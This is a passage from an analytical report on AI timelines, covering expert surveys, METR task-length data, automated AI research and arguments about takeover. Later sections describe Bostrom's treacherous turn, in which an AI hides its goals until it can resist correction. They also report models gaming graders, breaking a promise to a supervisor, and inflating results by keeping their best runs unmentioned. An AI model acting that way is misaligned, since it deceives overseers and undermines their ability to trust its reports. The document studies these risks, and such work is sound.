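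AI researchers were less sure of this around the time of Gates's forecast. In a survey carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of this by 2040. Müller and Bostrom then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of reaching that level, and within 30.

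| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on general AI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

People who attended conferences on general AI supplied 42 per cent of the replies, and they expected the quickest change. Among the most-cited authors, the median estimate was an even chance that superintelligence would arrive more than 30 years after human-level machines. These experts therefore considered a wait of decades plausible when Gates wrote, but they placed it after human-level machines, whereas he placed it before. Adding up to 30 years to 2040 gives a date by 2070, which is close to the estimate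 for D that follows from Gates's remarks.

The survey is better evidence of what people believed than of how long the step will take. Fewer than a third of those invited replied, and Müller and Bostrom did not ask them what would make the step take two years or thirty.

In a later and larger survey of AI researchers, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The survey is cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from RAND, which had polled experts itself in 1964. In effect, the respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task long before they took over all jobs, which is nearly the reverse of Gates's order. Full automation is a much stricter condition than W, however, so W could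 still come before 2047. The estimate for machines that outperform people at every task had also moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

### Smooth progress can still be fast

Progress is gradual if each improvement is small, even when the improvements come quickly. A sequence of small improvements can be over in months, so gradual progress may leave less time than many people assume.

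In Google DeepMind's plan for making general AI safe, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assumed that general ability would not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing and research effort increased fairly gradually. They deliberately assumed no limit on how much ability could rise in a given year. If AI takes over research and development, the inputs could grow much faster, and progress that is smooth relative to research effort could look like a jump when measured in years.

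Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute brings an improvement of about the same size, and four such improvements separate a useful AI from a dangerous one. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, all four improvements take eight years. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, each takes about ten weeks, and all four take less than ten months. Researchers could examine the same intermediate systems in both cases. A six-month safety test would be useful at the slower speed, but at the faster speed two better systems would exist before it finished.

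Shah and colleagues therefore wanted safety measures that developers could quickly add to their existing training methods. They also thought AI might have to do more of the safety work, because people might have too little time to notice a problem and respond. Smooth progress still helps, since developers can test each system before building a slightly stronger one and so get a series of warnings, though they may not have enough time to act on them.

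Economic statistics may miss the warnings. Imagine that AI accounts for 0.1 per cent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. The tenfold rate is invented and probably too high, but it makes the pattern easy to see:

| Year | Output from AI | All other output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 102.9 | 103.9 | 4% |
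| 2 | 10 | 106.0 | 116.0 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 109.2 | 209.2 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 112.4 | 1,112.4 | 432% |

AI grows at a constant rate, but judging by total output alone, the first year would look fairly ordinary and the economy would be unrecognisable three years later. This would not be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because a one-year doubling of output begins soon after year 2, before any four-year doubling is complete. Total output is therefore a poor measure of how smoothly AI is improving, and a poor warning for anyone who plans to wait until the economy changes.

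### How often technologies jump

A sudden jump would contradict both DeepMind's assumption and Christiano's. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the records of many technologies. They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. They found only ten that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress, along with several dozen that were smaller or less certain.

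Nuclear weapons are the best-known of the ten. Chemical explosives had improved slowly for centuries, and then the bombs of 1945 released thousands of times more energy for their weight. This jump happened because a chain reaction dies out in a small amount of uranium but explodes in a slightly larger one. If intelligence has a similar threshold, AI could jump in ability even when its inputs grow slowly, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected.

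Other jumps happened because someone spent far more than anyone had before. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship because its builders chose to make it that large. DeepMind's assumption doesn't rule out this kind of jump, since it covers only gradual increases in inputs. A company that suddenly used a hundred times as many chips to train one model could produce a similar jump without any new discovery.

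The AI Impacts researchers looked for dramatic cases, so their list can't give a reliable probability that any particular technology will jump. Still, they found only ten in a search that covered thousands of years. Davidson estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that AI would jump by more than ten years' progress at around human level.

Some apparent jumps also come from the choice of measure. The success rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between Claude Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. But if each project has five independent parts, as assumed earlier, the chance of getting each part right rose only from about 71 per cent to 84 per cent.

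### METR's measurements of task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the longest-running measurements of how quickly AI is improving at extended pieces of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

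p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually finishes them much faster.

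| Model | Date METR published the result | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent doublings have taken closer to four months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a professional forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought that forecast much too conservative, as she described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

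The speed of improvement is better established than the level that models have reached. The individual values have become very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest. In May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every alternative method. However, a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

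On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is worth pursuing, so it is harder to train models for such work than for programming.

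#### Real work inside AI companies

A more basic complaint is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used a higher standard of 80 per cent success. For September 2026, extending METR's trend with scores from a separate index of AI ability gave a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's real work, which would therefore be about:

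26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes

Naam also found that the real-world horizon of OpenAI's models had grown much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Anthropic had published too little data for a similar comparison, so the figures may understate what the best models can do. But the complaint is consistent with METR's own cautions. METR says its tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and it has found that agents perform worse on messier work.

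How much this matters for the gap depends mainly on the growth rate. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, starting from METR's value for Opus 4.6 and from Naam's much lower figure. The two figures are based on different standards of success, so the comparison is rough.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
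|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 12 minutes | 13.3 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Overestimating the starting level by a factor of 60 adds only two to three and a half years to the wait. Starting from 12 minutes, the wait would last three decades only if the doubling time lengthened to about 27 months. Naam's evidence of slower growth is therefore a bigger problem for short forecasts than his evidence of a lower starting point, but it covers only a few months, compared with seven years for METR's trend.

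A system that could finish a year-long software project might still be too poor at judgement, persuasion or physical work to threaten human control, so the table cannot give a date for D. It does show that someone who accepts the trend and expects danger soon after such systems arrive cannot also expect a gap of decades.

The doubling time could also shorten. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. This is an early and modest example of what DeepMind's researchers had in mind, in which progress stays smooth but takes less and less time.

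### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worried that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Christiano did not put a number on "high", and he gave this view in a lecture rather than in a forecast that explained its reasoning. He could reach it without giving up his belief in smooth progress, because in 2018 he already expected the change to take years, and the systems of 2026 are much more advanced than those he was writing about then.

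His warning is harder to fit with the economic half of his old forecast. For a four-year doubling of world output to finish by November 2029, it would have to have started in November 2025. If output grew by about 3 per cent in the first of those years, then the growth needed in each of the other three is:

(2 ÷ 1.03)^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 25%

No output figures published so far point to growth anywhere near that. A takeover within three years would therefore almost certainly come before the doubling that Christiano expected to see first, and probably before machines were doing a large share of the world's work.

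## Whether AI research is automated before the rest of the economy

AI could become dangerous before most jobs have changed if companies use it first to improve AI. Only a few thousand people do the research behind the strongest models, so machines could take over all of it with little effect on national employment. Progress might then speed up enough to bring the danger date, D, forward by many years, while the work date, W, barely changed.

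### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

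I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. His argument also leaves out how long each round of design takes. If each machine is only slightly better than its designer and takes longer to produce than the last, the improvements may never amount to an intelligence explosion.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is better than people at every intellectual task, so it could already do any desk job. In the version that worries people now, the machine only has to be good at AI research. It could still be useless at nursing or selling houses, so machines could become dangerous before they can do useful work across the economy.

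### How the loop works

AI research runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers think of a change to the way models learn and write the code for it.
2. They try the change on small models, using some of the company's chips.
3. If it works, the company can train a better model on the same number of chips.
4. Researchers use the better model to find the next change.

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, which is a weak form of the loop in which AI helps build better AI. The loop becomes an intelligence explosion only if each round makes the next one quicker. A shortage of chips can prevent that, because experiments and paying customers compete for the same chips. Some experiments also take weeks, however fast a model writes the code. Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

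A small example shows how much depends on that extra work. Suppose AI already does all of a company's research, the company buys no more chips, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes twelve months. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast. If the next doubling needs k times as much work as the last one, then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × k ÷ 2

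| Doubling | Months needed if k = 1.5 | Months needed if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 6.8 | 27 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 40.5 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 60.8 |
| Total | about 3 years | about 13 years |

The loop speeds up when k is below 2 and slows down when k is above 2. With k at 1.5, the formula allows any number of doublings within 48 months. No real process does this, so something the example leaves out would eventually stop the acceleration.

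The most obvious candidate is experiments. A common simplification treats labour and chips as equally important:

speed of research = √(labour × chips)

Doubling the number of AI researchers then makes research only 1.41 times as fast. With k still at 1.5, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 12.7 months, so the loop gradually slows down instead of accelerating. But if the company also doubles its chips, research is again twice as fast, and the second doubling takes nine months.

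Companies have been buying chips so quickly that the computing capacity the industry adds has been doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Nobody has measured k well for AI research, so the example can't show whether the real loop would accelerate.

### *AI 2027* and the eighteen months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of such a loop. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company that uses its strongest AI mostly for its own research. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. The story allows for bottlenecks, so even with 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer running, the company's software improves only about four times as fast as before.

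Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year when they published the scenario, but their median dates were later. In February 2026 two of them compared it with events so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's year from automated programming to superintelligence would take:

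12 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 18 months

Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also used 18 months in a 2026 worked example, but for a slightly different interval. That interval starts with the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It ends with AI that is better than top human experts at virtually every task. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls the figure a judgement made for the example.

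Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around the figure, assuming that AI makes research ten times as productive by the end of the interval and that the number of chips keeps growing. In the model, it takes about 15 months to get halfway and only about three more to finish. A forecast based on the first year's pace would therefore greatly overestimate the time remaining.

Firms also take much longer than eighteen months to reorganise. Even if every employer started on the day the automated coder arrived, many would still be running trials when AI surpassed the top experts.

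The same forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. Lifland and colleagues now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

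The various methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the arrival of an automated AI researcher. Their agreement is weak evidence because several of them use data about the same company, Anthropic, and will all be wrong if those data are misleading.

### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that the wider economy would be automated before AI research in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a March 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI. They gave two main reasons.

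They thought people overrate research as a source of economic growth. Much of the growth in output per worker comes from more and better equipment and from firms learning by doing. An AI that could work in ordinary jobs would therefore be worth far more than one that only did research, and companies would have a strong motive to build it.

They also thought research is hard to automate fully. Scientists reason about abstract problems, but they also supervise people, handle equipment and manage long projects. By the time AI can do all of that, it should be able to do most other jobs too, and will probably have started doing them. The public would then see AI spread through the whole economy before any explosion in research.

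Erdil and Barnett soon afterwards helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation. The argument is still serious, and it supports Gates's view that machines would do useful work before becoming dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect decades between the two.

The economic half of the argument is less relevant to D than to growth, because research may add little to a country's output each year and still produce the system that threatens human control. The other half is stronger, but it fits biology better than AI, where researchers do nearly all their work on computers and can often measure results within hours.

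Slow diffusion could also lead to AI research being automated before accountancy, even if one model could do both. The model's developer could use it for research immediately, long before most accountants' employers had adopted it.

The need for chips is a better reason to expect broad automation early. If research is limited by how many experiments a company can run, the company needs more computing power every year, and it pays for much of that power by selling AI to other firms. Investors can cover the cost for a while, but if customers find little use for AI, the money may run out before AI starts speeding up its own development.

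### How much of the research AI already does

AI has taken over programming more completely than any other part of AI research. In October 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. A year later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code for most teams at his company. In early 2026 he wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

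These shares are a poor measure of the speed of research. A company could have AI write all its code and finish no sooner, if its staff spent the time they saved on checking it. A share close to 100 per cent also can't rise much further, however good the models become.

The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor added eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this means for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives:

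8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Thomas Kwa settled on about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The true figure could be lower, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same job and people may ask for programs they don't need now that it is easy and fun. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

Making researchers 2.8 times as productive does not make AI progress 2.8 times as fast, since they still need chips. Kwa used a rule of thumb from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55:

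2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked in the opposite direction, from METR's finding about Anthropic to what AI must be doing for the staff. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more chips. If each used to supply half of it, doubling the total through software alone means improving software three times as fast:

(3 × 0.5) + 0.5 = 2

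She allowed for a range of two to three. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour's contribution has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then made an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which brought her figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

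The evidence about Anthropic also has gaps. METR's team investigated for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team's estimate falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models, and much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence the team found most informative.

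Still, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Its safety policy defines that threshold as AI having doubled the rate of progress, compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it.

### Tests on whole research projects

AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. Two studies in 2026 gave models a research question and left them to answer it.

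The first, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), was published in July. It took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the models could not have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

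The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken software and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had thought of hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automatic reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

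The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and two projects are a small sample. But an attempt at one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

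GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying techniques it had already learned. The figure was 35 per cent before David Owen and Lynette Bye adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average and look like an improvement. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this, but neither write-up made it clear, so a company using such a model would have to check everything it reported.

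Newer models that probably knew of the human method from their training did better but still did not match its results. This suggests that models struggle partly with carrying out ideas, as well as with having them.

Models do much better when the goal is a number they can keep checking. The AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no model produced a fundamentally new method. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague instruction. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction in its routine work between major breakthroughs.

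It is hard to reconcile the two failed projects and the failed invention with Cotra's estimate. If choosing questions and interpreting results takes a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI can't help with that, then even instant coding makes the researcher at most five times as fast:

1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

A tenfold increase would require the share to be no more than a tenth. The estimate may be too high. But the models in these tests were also older than those Anthropic's staff were using by October, and the company's progress may need less judgement than an original paper does. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, the loop could produce a lot of progress before poor judgement stopped it.

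### Two questions that should have had similar answers

The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers seems at first to support the reverse order, in which machines surpass people at every task decades before they take over all jobs. Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted the survey and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). According to Sarma and colleagues, it was still the most recent large survey of its kind in early 2026.

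| Survey | Machines outperform people at every task (median) | Full automation of labour (median) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Sarma and colleagues explain the difference by saying that full automation requires companies to put the machines to work. This would fit the slow spread of earlier technologies, but respondents were told to ignore whether anyone had adopted the machines. Both questions, one about all tasks and the other about all occupations, were about whether machines *could* do the work better and more cheaply.

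An occupation is largely a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do almost every occupation too, so the dates predicted for tasks and occupations should be close together. The 69-year difference mostly shows that the wording changed what people imagined.

The occupation question probably made respondents think of harder cases. It followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and asked people to name a job that machines would be among the last to master. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Different people also answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the conflicting answers.

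The survey is therefore weak evidence that D will come long before W. It is more useful for showing that both medians moved earlier between the two years. It also predates the agents that now finish whole freelance projects.

### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, was one of the better-known people who expected a fairly long wait for superintelligence. Earlier in 2026 he thought it was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed Patel among many people who had changed their forecasts that month.

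A major reason for expecting AI research to be automated early was how suddenly AI had become good at mathematics. The comparison between the two fields is only partly convincing, because a computer can check a proof or time a training run, but it can't quickly check which research question deserves six months of a company's chips. If such decisions matter most, AI may get better at AI research more slowly than it did at mathematics.

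Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Even a leading advocate of the view that broad automation will come first thus sees a 20% chance of something close to the reverse order within a little over two years. Lifland and colleagues give a roughly 40 to 60% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive a year earlier. Erdil's date for full automation is also at least fifteen years earlier than the 2055 to 2075 range that Gates's remarks imply for D, although machines able to do every job would already be about as capable as people.

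## Whether danger waits for superhuman machines

Erdil, Patel and the AI Futures Project all forecast when machines would match or surpass the best people. The fourth assumption of the staged prediction is that machines do no very serious harm until they are intelligent enough to threaten human control. Anyone who accepts that assumption can treat such a date as the start of the danger.

### Why weak machines look safe

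When a machine that is worse than people at most things makes a mistake, someone who knows the job can usually notice, switch it off and repair it, and the machine can't prevent this. A welding robot that misreads a part spoils a few car doors, and an engineer then corrects the program for every robot of that type. On this reasoning, failures stay local and even make later machines safer, until someone builds a machine that can outwit the people who would switch it off.

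The damage from a single failure is roughly:

harm = harm per hour × (hours to notice + hours to stop)

Both of these times are supposed to be short for a weak machine, but that depends on somebody noticing the problem, wanting to stop the machine and being able to do without it. A fast machine can do a lot of harm before anyone checks on it, even if it is stupid. A criminal using a machine to hurt people won't want to switch it off. A hospital may not be able to do without the system that manages its electricity, a difficulty Gates raised in December 2026.

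### Wiener's objection and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in 1960, the same year as Licklider's essay on partnership. He argued that machines often outperform people at particular tasks without being more intelligent, because they are faster and more precise. People may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. In theory they can still criticise and correct it, but too late to be of use, like a driver who decides to brake after the car has hit the wall.

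Wiener's main example was an IBM program that played draughts. It scored possible moves by weighting features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. Between games it reviewed earlier ones and adjusted the weights to favour whatever had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. In that small respect it was already beyond its maker's full control, although it was a narrow machine and still clumsy at finishing off a game it had almost won.

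Wiener saw a second problem besides speed, which was that machines carry out instructions literally. If a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, because real wars could not provide enough practice. If the games' scoring rewarded the wrong things, the machine might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. He concluded that when a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

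These dangers do not require a superhuman machine. Wiener worried about them even though he thought the brain would long remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intention it seems to have is the programmer's own, or a subsidiary one derived from it by the programmer's rules, and that apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what someone has put in.

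This is a fair answer to Wiener's comparison of intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up directing their masters, because a machine without a will is not much like a slave. But it doesn't answer his example of the bottle factory, which has no will either. The owner's instruction was to maximise production. Subsidiary intentions followed from it by exactly the kind of rule Samuel described, and they led to the ruinous stockpile because nobody had checked them.

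Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on one of Wiener's earlier papers, writing that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He noted that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, partly because Wiener then expected computers to remain far simpler than the brain. Samuel's verdict fits the two decades after 1960 well, but computers then mostly did what programmers had spelled out, and few could act on anything beyond their own printouts. Today, training rather than a programmer produces the rules by which a model gets from an instruction to a plan, and developers then have to find out what those rules are.

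### Bostrom's treacherous turn

Wiener described machines that go wrong because people are slow to notice. The machine Bostrom described would behave perfectly for as long as anyone could correct it, so nobody could notice its faults.

The scenario in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, begins much like Gates's prediction. Over several decades, AI takes over more and more useful work in trains, cars, factories, homes and armies. A driverless truck swerves into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame these accidents on poor judgement by the machines, so engineers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. People conclude from decades of good statistics that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

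In Bostrom's scenario, a research group then makes progress on general AI. The researchers test their system in a sandbox, a computer environment that prevents it from affecting anything outside, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who objects has to contend with a long history of false alarms, several rich industries and excellent test results. The researchers let the system out, and it turns on them. Bostrom explained that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous", and called the change a treacherous turn.

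The system may have been biding its time, but Bostrom also described a version without early deceit. Suppose an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best it can do is give useful answers, be charming and earn money, and it gets better at these every year. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Its goal is the same, but it now has more ways to pursue it, and it may have reason to hide its plan until nobody can stop it.

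The scenario requires an AI whose goals conflict with what people want and extend beyond its current task. The AI must also be able to tell that acting early would fail, and its developers must be unable to read its intentions from its inner workings. Finally, it must go from too weak to strong enough without revealing its intentions. This last condition seems the most doubtful if AI improves in small steps, since some systems should misjudge their own strength, act too soon and get caught. But the faster the steps come, the fewer such failures people will have time to see.

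#### What a clean record is worth

Even someone who finds the scenario unlikely has to accept part of the argument, which is that good behaviour by weak machines is poor evidence about strong ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would turn on people if it could. A trustworthy model passes every test, and a treacherous one passes each test with probability q. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is treacherous:

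P = (0.1 × qⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × qⁿ + 0.9)

| Chance that a treacherous model passes each test | Chance that the model is treacherous after 300 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 10% |

If a treacherous model slips up once in a hundred tests, 300 clean results almost rule out treachery, but if it never slips up, they leave the developer's original 10 per cent estimate unchanged. A more capable model should slip up less often, so the same clean record is weaker evidence as models improve. Decades of safe driverless trucks would not help much either, because a truck that can only steer has no opportunity to act treacherously.

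### Training a model to please its grader

Experiments on real models have found a milder version of this problem. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever earns a high score from the grader used in training behave the same as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The study was by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception.

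Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different collection of invented documents. One collection described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming job that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They used documents instead of simply telling the model what the grader wanted because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and act accordingly.

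They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one long training run, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

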